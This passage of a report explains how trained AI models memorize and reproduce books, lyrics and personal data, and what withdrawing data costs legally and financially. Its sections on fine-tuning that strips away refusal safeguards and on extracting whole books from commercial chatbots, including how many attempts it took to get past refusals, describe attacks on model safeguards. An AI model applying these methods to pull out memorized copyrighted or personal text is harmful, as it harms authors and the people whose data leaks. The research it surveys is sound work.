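Synthetic datasets spread data further, because people who never used the teacher can download its output. If the output includes a page of the novel, anyone with the file can find and delete that page, which is easier than removing it from weights. Subtler traces are harder to remove. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating synthetic data, describes work by Meeus and colleagues, who could use the frequencies of short word sequences in synthetic text alone to infer whether particular records had been in the generator's training data. Very unusual records were harder to detect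 this way, because the generator seldom produced anything like them.

### Stored text without the safeguards

A fine-tuned model can keep the data its base model stored but lose the safeguards that hid it. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested this on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, all of which refuse direct requests for long passages from copyrighted books. They fine-tuned the models to expand plot summaries into prose, as a commercial writing assistant might, then gave them summaries of passages from 81 books outside the fine-tuning data.

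The main measure is the share of a book's words that the model reproduced in runs of at least five consecutive words, excluding phrases already in the summary. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.4%, and its longest run was 26 words. After fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone, the three models averaged 48.5% on books by other authors. For some books the share exceeded 80%, and the longest run was over 460 words.

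The recovered text can't have come from Murakami's novels. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels had a similar effect in a test on *The Handmaid's Tale*, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that training on published prose restores a model's access to books it stored during pretraining.

A test on Meta's Llama-3.1-405B supports this. Meta published versions from before and after the training that made the model an assistant, so the two can be compared. The earlier version reproduced up to 92% of a book. The assistant version reproduced 10.5% to 24.5%, and after fine-tuning on Murakami's work, it reproduced 49.7% to 80.3%. Assistant training had evidently hidden much of the text without removing it.

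There are good reasons not to treat the 48.5% as half a readable book. In the tests on other authors, 77% of the matching words were in runs of five to nine words, and runs of 50 words or more covered roughly 3% of the average book. Liu and colleagues also pooled 100 attempts at each passage, so a user who asked once would get much less. But chance doesn't explain the strongest cases, such as GPT-4o reproducing 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of more than 50 words.

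The effect may also be narrower than the study's title suggests. The fine-tuning task was to write literary prose, and the weak result with machine-written stories suggests that fine-tuning on a hospital's discharge letters might bring back little memorized text. The models reproduced far more text from popular books than from obscure ones, so they might reproduce little of our novelist's book. Some of the text may have come from quotations on the web rather than whole books, although 80 of the 81 books are in known pirate collections. Developers also dispute that weights "store copies".

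Despite these objections, a developer can't rely on refusal training alone to honor a withdrawal, because a customer who fine-tunes the model could undo that training by accident. A filter that runs outside the model is harder to undo, and Google's filter blocked some output even from the fine-tuned Gemini. But a filter works only where the host runs the model, so someone who downloads DeepSeek's weights doesn't get one.

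### Family trees on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models, lets people record which model they started from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these records to draw family trees for the 1.86 million models then on the site. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded descendants over five generations, and some other trees were nearly 40 generations deep. Merged models were much rarer than other kinds of derived model.

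Newer counts are larger. Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, lists 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family and 82,506 from Google's models. People added about 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives, according to Fortune (2026), perhaps because it counts differently. Many of these derivatives are only compressed copies. Alibaba has released more than 460 open Qwen models, so Hugging Face's count averages about 330 derivatives per model, though they are surely spread very unevenly.

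People use even distant descendants of base models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) finds that 7% of downloads go to models at least two steps removed from their base.

These trees leave out a great deal because Laufer and colleagues could count only the parents that people had recorded, and they warn that many other models may be related. A third of the models had no description page. Recorded parents can also be hard to find. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes some models whose parent is listed only on the description page and others whose parent is listed only in a configuration file. Training data is also hard to trace. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined 152,246 models, nearly all with at least one like from a user, and could link only 26%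 of them to a named training dataset.

Model documentation also gets shorter with each generation. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's description was on average about twice as long as its child's. In 15% of some 320,000 parent-child pairs, the child had a different licence from its parent. The new licence was often more permissive and sometimes appeared to breach the parent's terms. A restriction that the first developer added because of a data agreement may therefore be gone two generations later.

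Family trees also trace models through their weights rather than their training data. Laufer and colleagues treat two sizes of the same Qwen release as separate families because neither started from the other's weights. If Alibaba trained both on the novel, withdrawing it would affect both families. A model trained on Qwen's output might not appear in either tree.

### LAION-5B and Stable Diffusion 1.5

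The longest-running public test of withdrawing data from open models began with LAION-5B, a list of 5.8 billion links to captioned web images published by the German non-profit LAION. On December 19, 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 1,008 of the links led to known or likely images of child sexual abuse. LAION (2024) says it took the dataset down at once and urged everyone with a copy to delete or clean it.

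LAION released a cleaned version of its dataset in August 2024, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations. Many of those links were probably dead. Because a dataset consists of separate entries, people with old copies could clean them by comparing the two versions and deleting every entry missing from the new one. LAION had also removed tens of millions of other entries, so the comparison didn't reveal which links were illegal.

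Nobody could clean the models trained on the data in the same way. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator released by Runway in 2022, was trained on parts of LAION-5B. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), people downloaded it more than 6 million times from Hugging Face in the month before it disappeared in August 2024. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quotes Runway calling the removal a "planned deprecation" of unmaintained research models. Thiel had wanted distributors to withdraw such models because they could still produce abuse imagery.

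The model stayed available on Civitai, another site for sharing models, along with hundreds of models derived from it. It also returned to Hugging Face, where *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) put its downloads at more than 3 million a month. Runway's own page was gone, so these downloads presumably came from re-uploads. One copy, still online in August 2026, is labeled a mirror of the deprecated original (Hugging Face, *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*). Another exists because Runway took its page down (Hugging Face, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*).

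People also kept building on the model. The *diffusiondb-sd15-lora* adapter on Hugging Face lists Runway's deleted page as its base, and its maker trained it on images generated by early versions of Stable Diffusion. It therefore inherits from LAION-5B through both copied weights and synthetic data.

It is less clear which of the withdrawn images influenced the weights. According to its documentation, the model was trained mainly on the English-language part of LAION-5B and filtered selections from it. Fewer than half of the entries that LAION matched using Thiel's list were in that part. IEEE Spectrum states as fact that the model was trained on abuse images. This is very likely, but the public records don't identify which ones. Stability AI, which paid for the original training, says it filtered the data for its later models. That protects people who switch to those models but doesn't change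 the old one.

### Hosted models and released weights

A company that hosts its customers' fine-tunes can avoid most of this because it knows which base model each one uses, and an adapter doesn't work without its base. When OpenAI shut down its original GPT-3 models in January 2024, the fine-tunes built on them also stopped working. But a host can't withdraw answers it has already sent, or student models that other companies trained on those answers.

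A developer can't switch off model weights once it has released them. The Apache 2.0 licence, one of the most common for open models, is irrevocable, so the developer generally can't cancel the permission it gave. However, it can't grant rights in the novelist's book, so she may still have a claim. Stable Diffusion 1.5's licence calls for users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version, which helps only if there is a version without the withdrawn data and someone checks that users have switched to it.

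Hosting sites can remove individual copies, but these tend to reappear on other sites. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) reports that after Civitai banned models made to imitate real people, about 5,000 of them reappeared on Hugging Face.

### A cascade of 1,000 fine-tunes

Suppose a host rebuilds its 400-billion-weight base model without the novel, at the earlier cost of $190 million, and 1,000 customers have fine-tuned the old version. The customers can't simply move their adapters to the new model, because each adapter fits the exact weights it was trained on. If each customer trains on 100 million tokens, retraining an adapter takes 168 chip-hours and costs about $460 per customer. The table assumes that 900 customers each spend $10,000 on testing, as in the earlier example, and that the other 100, which are banks, hospitals and similar organisations, each spend $250,000.

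| Step | Number | Cost of each | Total | Who normally pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the base model | 1 | $190 million | $190 million | Developer |
| Repeat the fine-tuning | 1,000 | $460 | $0.5 million | Customers |
| Test ordinary products | 900 | $10,000 | $9 million | Customers |
| Test regulated products | 100 | $250,000 | $25 million | Customers |

The customers' share is $34.5 million, or 15% of the total, and almost none of it is for computing. If the developer instead waits for its next planned base model, it doesn't have to pay for a special rebuild, and the customers bear nearly all of the remaining cost. Many of them would have had to move eventually, so the withdrawal costs them only what it takes to move sooner.

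Customers that used the old base to write their fine-tuning examples have to replace those examples too, and others may have deleted theirs. Each customer's own customers then have to wait for its new model before they can retrain theirs. If each generation takes three weeks, five generations take 15 weeks after the new base arrives, and 40 generations take more than two years.

If the novel was only in one customer's fine-tuning set, that customer rebuilds a single adapter and the other 999 do nothing. Legal Layer's *How Do You Delete a User From a Model You Already Fine-Tuned?* recommends planning for this kind of rebuild.

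Hosting terms generally leave these costs with the customer. They typically let the provider retire models after notice and limit its liability to about what the customer paid in the previous year. A hospital that paid $20,000 in fees could then recover at most that much of its $250,000, and only if it had a valid claim. When OpenAI announced the GPT-3 shutdown in July 2023, it told customers to fine-tune replacements and offered them support and priority access to newer models. It promised to cover the costs of other customers, who had to reprocess their text with its new embedding models. Providers can choose to pay, but customers have little right to insist on it. Users of open models have even weaker rights, since the usual licences disclaim all warranties and there may be no fee to refund.

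### Telling downstream users

Under the GDPR, an organisation that erases personal data must tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If it made the data public, it must also take reasonable steps to inform others who are processing it. Legal Layer explains that California requires a business to pass deletion requests to its service providers and contractors and to notify third parties that received the data. Whether either law covers a developer that shared only weights depends on whether the weights count as personal data.

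In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to destroy models derived from customers' biometric data and to tell third parties holding the data or models to delete them too. The FTC issued that order to punish unlawful collection. According to Legal Layer, no California court or regulator has yet ordered a company to delete one person's data from a model.

Copyright law has no comparable general duty to notify, so the novelist depends on contracts. Her publisher's licence could require the developer to notify its customers, and the developer's terms could require those customers to pass the notice on and switch to a clean version, as CNIL recommends for personal data. The EU's AI Act requires developers to keep documentation up to date for companies that build on their models, including details of the training data's type and origin. However, the Act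 exempts most open-source models from this duty and doesn't specifically mention withdrawals.

Even a clear duty to pass on withdrawal notices would work badly over several generations of models. If each recipient has an 80% chance of passing a notice on, someone five steps away receives it only about a third of the time (0.8^5 = 0.33). Real figures may be worse. Jewitt and colleagues found that when a model came with a complete licence and copyright notice, only 5.75% of the applications using it had kept the notice, although the licences require it. A hosting site could do better by placing a warning on every model with a withdrawn ancestor on record, but it would miss models whose makers never recorded an ancestor.

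## What developers say their models have memorized

Users can learn from a warning on a model's page that an earlier model it derives from was trained on the novel, but not how much of the book the weights still contain. The original developer is in the best position to find out, but it may have to defend its answer in court.

Much of the dispute depends on the difference between what a model has stored and what it outputs. Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, considers training data memorized if someone could reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it from the model. Extraction is when a user deliberately gets the model to generate such a copy, and regurgitation is when the model generates one regardless of the user's intent. A developer can therefore truthfully report that its chatbot almost never regurgitates training text even if the model has memorized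 a great deal of it.

### Measures of memorization

The usual test is for verbatim extraction. A researcher samples passages of 100 consecutive tokens from the training data, gives the model the first 50 tokens of each (about 37 words), and checks whether its most likely continuation matches the other 50 exactly. In their model reports, developers often publish the share of sampled passages that match.

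In normal use, a chatbot picks its tokens partly by chance, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Probabilistic extraction therefore measures the chance that the model produces the exact passage, which is the product of the chances for each token:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) counts a 50-token passage as extracted if the model has at least a 0.1% chance of generating all of it verbatim. That takes an average chance of about 87% per token. If every token has a 90% chance, the chance for the whole passage is about 0.5%.

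Near-verbatim extraction counts passages with small differences, such as a changed word or comma, as well as exact copies. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. An early Llama model had a 14.3% chance of continuing one passage exactly. Its most likely continuation differed slightly from the book, so the usual test would record no memorization. Adding the chances of just two slightly altered versions brings the total to 35.8%.

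These tests apply to single passages. For a whole book, researchers report the share recovered, which is the combined length of the extracted passages divided by the book's length.

### One chapter, many answers

Suppose a model has partly memorized a chapter of the novel. It gives each correct next token a 97% chance when a tester supplies the preceding page, and a 90% chance when the tester supplies only the title and chapter number. If p is the chance of obtaining the exact passage in one attempt, the chance of obtaining it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table applies this formula to the invented figures.

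| What the tester supplies | Length of the exact match | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preceding page | 10 tokens | 74% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Preceding page | 50 tokens | 22% | 91% | Over 99.9% |
| Preceding page | 500 tokens | 0.00002% | 0.0002% | 0.02% |
| Title and chapter | 10 tokens | 35% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| Title and chapter | 50 tokens | 0.5% | 5% | 99% |

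A developer who asks a model for a work once, by title, and requires 50 matching tokens to count it as memorized will almost certainly find nothing. A plaintiff testing the same model will probably get the passage by supplying the preceding page and trying ten times.

Published figures for OLMo 2 32B, an open model from Ai2, vary in the same way. The figures in the next table are all for Wikipedia passages, although the samples may differ. The first and last come from *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), and the other two from the paper on near-verbatim risk.

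| What counts as a match | Share of passages |
|---|---|
| Likeliest continuation, 50 tokens, exact | 0.74% |
| At least a 0.1% chance, 50 tokens, exact | 1.42% |
| At least a 0.1% chance, 50 tokens, small differences allowed | 2.57% |
| Likeliest continuation, 10 tokens, exact | 7.54% |

### Separating memory from prediction

The 7.54% overstates memorization, because a good language model can often predict ten tokens of ordinary prose that it has never seen. Cooper and colleagues ran the same test on Wikipedia articles from after the model's training cutoff, and the model completed 1.84% of the passages. Prediction alone would therefore account for about a quarter of the apparent memorization. With 50 tokens, the rate for new articles was close to zero.

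They turn this comparison into a formal test. The researcher scores N comparison passages that the model can't have seen, then calculates for each suspected passage

(1 + number of comparison passages that score at least as high) ÷ (N + 1)

A suspected passage that ranks above all 999 comparison passages has a p-value of 0.001. If the comparison is fair, a passage the model had never seen would have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking that high.

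Without such controls, almost any method can appear to work. An earlier study found a prompt that made a model produce a famous remark by hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and treated this as evidence of memorization. Cooper and colleagues repeated the result with Llama 2 13B. They then found a prompt that made the model produce a remark that basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after its training ended.

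In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) makes a similar objection to the study in which fine-tuned models reproduced much of 81 books. Cooper argues that the study's five-word matches are too short to prove memorization and that its prompts may have leaked some of the wording. The study also reported no controls. Cooper accepts the longest passages, which run to hundreds of words, as genuine extraction. People considering lawsuits had asked Cooper about citing the study, and they too have a reason to prefer a measure that favors their case.

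### Books in open-weight models

An average over a whole corpus is a poor guide to how much of any particular book a model has memorized. Cooper and colleagues (2025) therefore tested 200 books individually on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers are known to have used. In each book, a new test passage started about every ten characters, which produced roughly 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*.

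By this measure, most of the models had not memorized most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *1984* and the first Harry Potter book almost entirely, and it reproduced a nearly perfect copy of the Harry Potter book from only the opening words. This undermines the claim that models learn only abstract patterns. The variation between books also makes class actions harder, because showing that a model memorized J. K. Rowling's book doesn't show that it memorized a less famous author's.

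The first-principles paper examined four books more closely in the same model, comparing each with a later book by the same author that the model couldn't have been trained on. By this test, the model had memorized 31.3% of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but practically none of *Killer Instinct*.

Most of this text would never appear in normal use. For *The Da Vinci Code*, the cutoff for counting a passage as memorized was a probability of 10⁻²¹. This was higher than the probability the model assigned to any comparable passage in the author's newer book, once the researchers had removed quotations from older works. Obtaining a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3×10²¹ attempts, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at 1,000 attempts a second. Within 100,000 attempts, the researchers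 could expect to recover 12.3% of the book exactly, or 18.7% if they allowed small differences.

A plaintiff who quoted 68.5% and Meta quoting 12.3% would both be accurate. The higher figure better indicates whether the weights still contain the book. The lower one is closer to what a determined user could extract, though few users would make 100,000 attempts.

### Books from commercial chatbots

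Companies that sell access to a model usually add refusals and filters, so results for open-weight models may not apply to their products. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They tried 13 books, 11 of them still under copyright in the United States, and counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. The table shows their best result for the first Harry Potter book. The cost excludes the attempts needed to get past initial refusals.

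| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Attempts to get past refusals | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 258 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% | 9,070 words | None needed | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% | 6,337 words | None needed | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% | 821 words | 5,179 | $1.37 |

The table does not rank the four companies, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and reported the most successful run. They also mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized heavily. Even so, most of the experiments on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. As a control, they tested a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs, and none of the models could continue it.

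GPT-4.1 reproduced about 3,200 words before refusing to continue past the first chapter, so its low score doesn't show that it had memorized little. The companies have since replaced all four models, and these results can't show how much the current ones would reproduce.

### What developers have said

Developers deny most firmly that a model's weights contain copies of its training data. In October 2023, Google told the US Copyright Office that "there is no copy of the training data" in the model. OpenAI told the same office that models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from". Neither statement includes a measured rate of memorization. According to the 2025 study of open-weight models, AI companies have typically argued in court that a model contains only "statistical correlations".

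Other statements concern how often a model repeats its training data. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining regurgitation* that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the Copyright Office in 2023 that research showed extremely small rates of memorization. In January 2024, shortly after the *New York Times* sued it, OpenAI called regurgitation "a rare bug that we are working to drive to zero" but gave no rate.

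Meta did publish memorization rates in its July 2024 report on the Llama 3 models. For 50-token English passages, the average verbatim rate was about 0.6% for the model with 70 billion weights and 1.1% for the one with 405 billion. The smaller model belongs to the family in which researchers later found nearly all of *Harry Potter*. The two findings are compatible because a 130,000-token novel is such a small part of a 15-trillion-token corpus that memorizing all of it would raise the average by less than 0.000001 percentage points. Memorizing ten thousand such novels would raise it by less than 0.01 percentage points.

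In September 2026, OpenAI gave a New York court a much lower figure in its dispute with the *Times* and other publishers. Rijo reports that OpenAI's expert searched 20 million logged conversations and found 24 cases of verbatim regurgitation, a rate of 0.00012%. The *Times*'s expert found a rate of 0.00011%. The longest passages were 29 and 43 words.

The publishers' experts also ran more than 250 million prompts to try to extract the publishers' articles, some on models OpenAI had never released. They obtained parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works in dispute, and on average less than 4.4% of each. These results are much better for OpenAI than the Harry Potter results are for its competitors, perhaps because a typical news article appears in far fewer copies than a bestseller.

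The 0.00012% figure measures what users received, so it can't support OpenAI's 2023 statement about what its models store. Even at that rate, a service with a billion conversations a day would regurgitate passages from these publishers' articles about 1,200 times a day.

### When a model counts as anonymous

The EU's GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information. If a developer can show that its model is anonymous, nobody could use the GDPR to demand erasure from the weights, although the developer would still have duties for the stored training data.

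The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 says that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and leaves regulators to decide case by case. To show that a model is anonymous, its developer has to show that there is an insignificant risk of someone extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or of users obtaining such data through their questions, even unintentionally. The assessment has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, so it can't be limited to the questions customers ordinarily ask.

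According to the opinion, if a developer unlawfully trained a model on personal data but then made the model anonymous, the GDPR would not apply to the model's later operation, as long as that operation involves no other personal data.

Regulators have disagreed about whether large language models store personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that they don't. The EDPB's opinion, adopted that December, relies much more on evidence. It expects developers to document their tests, including tests for regurgitation and for reconstructing training data. If a regulator can't confirm from the documentation a developer's claim that its model contains no personal data, it may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

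The usual 50-token test can miss memorized phone numbers because each is only a few tokens long. A model could reveal thousands of them and still score zero. A short match is weak evidence that a model has memorized ordinary prose, which is predictable, but it is stronger evidence for a phone number, which is not. If a model assigns a 1% probability to a woman's real number after her name, and less than one in a million to each of 999 made-up numbers, it has very probably memorized hers. A developer relying on an average like Meta's would miss this.

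### Whether the weights contain a copy

Courts have disagreed in copyright cases about whether a model's weights contain copies of its training data. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, in a case about nine songs whose lyrics ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple questions. OpenAI argued that its models' weights reflect the training data as a whole and do not store particular texts. The court held that the weights contained the lyrics in a reproducible form, and that this was a reproduction under EU law, separate from the chatbot's answers.

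The court also held that the EU exception for text and data mining didn't cover these copies, because storing complete lyrics goes beyond analysing them. It ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics in its models and reproducing them in answers, to disclose information about its use of them, and to pay damages. The court refused OpenAI's request for six months to adapt. OpenAI has appealed.

The same court ruled for GEMA again on July 31, 2026, this time against Suno over six songs. According to Conventus Law, the court prohibited four acts: copying the songs for training in the United States, reproducing them in Germany through memorization in the model, making them available to the public by offering the model, and reproducing them in the output. It applied American law to the training and rejected Suno's fair-use defence. It also held that Suno owes damages and must reveal how extensively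 it used the songs. Six weeks later, Suno released version 6 and retired the models it had been offering.

The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) says the court compared the model with JPEG and MP3 files, which compress a picture or a song and lose some detail. The comparison is a good answer to the argument that weights can't hold a copy because they are only numbers, since an MP3 is only numbers too. But unlike an MP3, which reliably plays one song, a model may produce a passage only rarely or after a particular prompt. Okoń, in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, questions whether such a probabilistic encoding, which nobody can perceive directly, should count as reproduction.

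A filter on the chatbot could prevent infringing answers, but it would satisfy only part of the Munich orders because the lyrics would still be in the weights, which the court treated as a separate infringement. To comply fully, a developer would have to remove the lyrics from the model or stop using it in Germany.

A week before the first Munich ruling, the High Court in London had reached the opposite conclusion in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported into Britain, because making it had involved copying Getty's photographs. The judge held that a model which does not store or reproduce the works is not an infringing copy of them. Getty received permission to appeal on this point in December 2025.

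The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. The Munich court saw lyrics that the chatbot had produced and inferred that the weights contained them. Getty's argument didn't depend on showing that Stable Diffusion had memorized any particular photograph. A British court that saw a model reproduce most of a novel might decide that the Getty ruling didn't apply.

Lemley and Cooper (2026) report in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* that no American court has yet decided whether a model contains a copy of what it has memorized. American judges have generally rejected the broader claim that a model is an infringing derivative work simply because of its training data. Lemley and Cooper think courts will probably find a copy only where the work is straightforward to extract, a result they consider unsatisfying. Lemley formerly represented Meta, Anthropic and Stability AI in copyright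 cases, and says he had no clients as of July 2026.

Under their test, the first Harry Potter book would probably count as copied in Llama 3.1 70B, which can recite it from a few opening words. *The Da Vinci Code* is a less clear case, because the model would never output most of the text it memorized. A developer could change the legal status of a hosted model by improving its refusals, without removing anything from its weights. Developers who release their weights would gain less from this, because users can bypass the refusals.

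The Indian news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in November 2024. The court framed questions about storing ANI's articles for training, using them to generate answers, fair dealing, and jurisdiction. None of these questions directly addresses whether trained weights contain a copy of the articles.

*Like Company*, which a Hungarian publisher brought against Google, is the EU Court of Justice's first generative AI case. On November 3, 2026, the Court's adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, recommended that it not answer the questions about training. According to the Court's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026), he reasoned that nothing showed Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles, and that training is not an "online use" of a press publication.

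In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Szpunar (2026) discusses training to assist the Court, although the Court may set the training questions aside. He thinks training involves acts of reproduction, and he treats the trained model as a separate issue. He warns that some of his views on hypothetical matters are provisional. The Court doesn't have to follow him, and if it sets those questions aside, its judgment won't settle whether the Munich court was right about weights.

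### Why a developer might understate memorization

A developer that admits memorization may make itself liable. A Munich court held that the lyrics in OpenAI's weights were themselves an infringement, and under the GDPR, personal data in the weights would expose the model to erasure requests. An American court could order the destruction of a model it considered an infringing copy. The London ruling gives developers more protection, however, and admitting that a model has memorized a public-domain book such as *Frankenstein* carries no copyright risk.

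Testing also creates evidence that an opponent in court can demand. Ahmed and colleagues note that in the two American rulings on training in 2025, from lawsuits against Anthropic and Meta, the judges found no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce the plaintiffs' books. A table of memorized books from either company could have supplied that evidence. The EDPB's opinion partly reverses the incentive to avoid testing, because a developer without tests can't support a claim that its model is anonymous. But a developer that wants to make this claim still has a reason to choose tests it expects to pass.

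Outsiders can't easily check a developer's claims about what its models have memorized. Companies keep their training data secret, and the public versions of their models generally don't reveal the token probabilities that probabilistic extraction requires. If a model refuses to output a text, a researcher can't tell whether the model has memorized it. A researcher could easily expose a false denial about *Harry Potter* for a few dollars, but hardly anyone will run the same experiment on our novelist's book.

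These three points show that developers have a motive to report low numbers, but developers have good replies. One is that lying is dangerous when a court can force disclosure. OpenAI had to hand over 20 million conversations, and its opponents' experts then found almost exactly the rate it had reported. That is real evidence that companies don't just invent low numbers. However, a newspaper with a large legal budget needed nearly three years to get this disclosure, so most authors can't rely on the same protection.

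A developer may also report a narrow measure in good faith. Researchers adopted the 50-token exact match to avoid false alarms, and it lets readers compare models. Broader measures used to be impractical, so Meta could hardly have published them in 2024. A reliable estimate of near-verbatim risk could require about 100,000 samples for one passage until March 2026, when Cooper and colleagues reduced the work to the equivalent of about 20 samples.

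Developers also object that extraction tests do not reflect ordinary use. This is a valid objection when estimating how often readers get a free copy of an article, for which 24 cases in 20 million conversations is better evidence than 250 million adversarial prompts. However, how often copies appear in ordinary use does not establish whether the weights contain one.

### Falsehood, selective measurement and not looking

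Suppose the novelist asks a developer whether its model has memorized her book. An employee who knows that an internal test recovered three chapters might falsely answer "no". The company might instead reply that its average memorization rate is 0.6%, which is true but doesn't answer her question. Or it might say that it has no evidence of memorization because nobody has tested her book.

There is little public evidence that developers have deliberately made false statements about memorization. Google said in 2023 that a model contains no copy of its training data, which is very hard to reconcile with Gemini 2.5 Pro's reproduction of 76.8% of a Harry Potter book. But that model came later, and Google could say that by "copy" it meant a stored file. A developer that repeated the statement today without explaining what it meant by "copy" would mislead most readers.

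Selective measurement is easier to document. Meta's average and OpenAI's rate for ordinary conversations both appear accurate, but they leave out what a particular author most needs to know, which is whether the model has memorized their work. Developers can publish these figures honestly, but it would be dishonest to use either as proof that the weights contain no one's work.

Developers that haven't tested for memorization are the hardest to judge, because an outsider can't tell whether they were avoiding evidence or had other priorities. Cost is a reasonable excuse for not testing everything. A single pass through the whole corpus takes about a third as many operations as training, or roughly $63 million for the $190 million model discussed earlier. But testing one book costs far less. Testing a passage every ten characters in the novel means running about 57,000 passages, or 5.7 million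 tokens, through the 400-billion-weight model, which takes about three chip-hours and costs less than $10.

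## Penalties, audits and the decision to comply

A developer that tests its model for the novelist's book and finds that it has memorized three chapters still has to decide how to respond. It can leave the book out of future training, filter the model's output, edit the weights, rebuild the model, retire it, or pay her for permission to keep using the book. Penalties make the cheaper responses riskier.

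### When a rebuild pays

Rebuilding makes financial sense if

C < q × P + L + B

where C is the cost of the rebuild, q the chance of a penalty without it, P the size of that penalty, L the licence income the developer would otherwise lose, and B the value of the reputation at stake.

The GDPR's highest fines are 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, or $2 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion. At $2 per chip-hour, the training run in the earlier example costs $140 million. If L and B are zero, the break-even chance q for the rebuild is 140 ÷ 2,000, or 7%. At the $190 million used in most of the earlier examples, it is 9.5%.

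Regulators rarely impose fines near the maximum. If the likely fine is $200 million, a $140 million rebuild costs less than the expected fine only when the chance of being fined exceeds 70%. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by the privacy group noyb in which only 1.3% of cases before EU data protection authorities from 2018 to 2023 ended in a fine. At that rate, even a $2 billion fine has an expected cost of $26 million. But a dispute with a leading AI company would attract more attention than the average complaint, so its chance of ending in a fine is probably higher than 1.3%.

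The inequality compares only rebuilding and doing nothing, but cheaper responses may also reduce the risk. The next table assumes a $2 billion penalty and a $190 million rebuild. The probabilities and the other costs are invented, and amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Response | Direct cost and lost sales | Chance of a penalty afterwards | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude the data from future training | 0 | 12% | 240 |
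| Also filter the output | 1 | 6% | 121 |
| Also edit the weights | 2 | 5% | 102 |
| Rebuild | 190 | 0% | 190 |
| Retire the model before a replacement is ready | 1,000 | 0% | 1,000 |
| Pay the owner to let the data stay | 60 | 0% | 60 |

Rebuilding is a better choice than exclusion alone here, but a filter and an edit together cost about half as much as a rebuild, even with the remaining risk included. The developer prefers paying the owner to making the edit as long as the owner asks for no more than $102 million. But if the weights themselves infringe, as the Munich court held, hiding the output may not lower the risk, and rebuilding becomes the better choice unless the owner accepts payment.

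Rebuilding a model can also disrupt customers. *AI model disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2024) concludes that retraining for every request would make most large systems practically unusable, because each new version could break software built around the previous one.

### Orders to delete models

The FTC has the longest record of ordering companies to delete models. Its 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, covered algorithms that "originated, in whole or in part, from" that data, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). Its 2021 settlement with the photo-storage company Everalbum gave the company 90 days to destroy its affected models.

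| Company | Year | What it had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | 2019 | Algorithms derived from Facebook users' data |
| Everalbum | 2021 | Face-recognition models trained on users' photos |
| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo | 2022 | Models trained on children's data from a weight-loss app |
| Ring | 2023 | Models derived from home-security videos that staff had viewed unlawfully |
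| Rite Aid | 2023 | Models derived from customers' biometric data |

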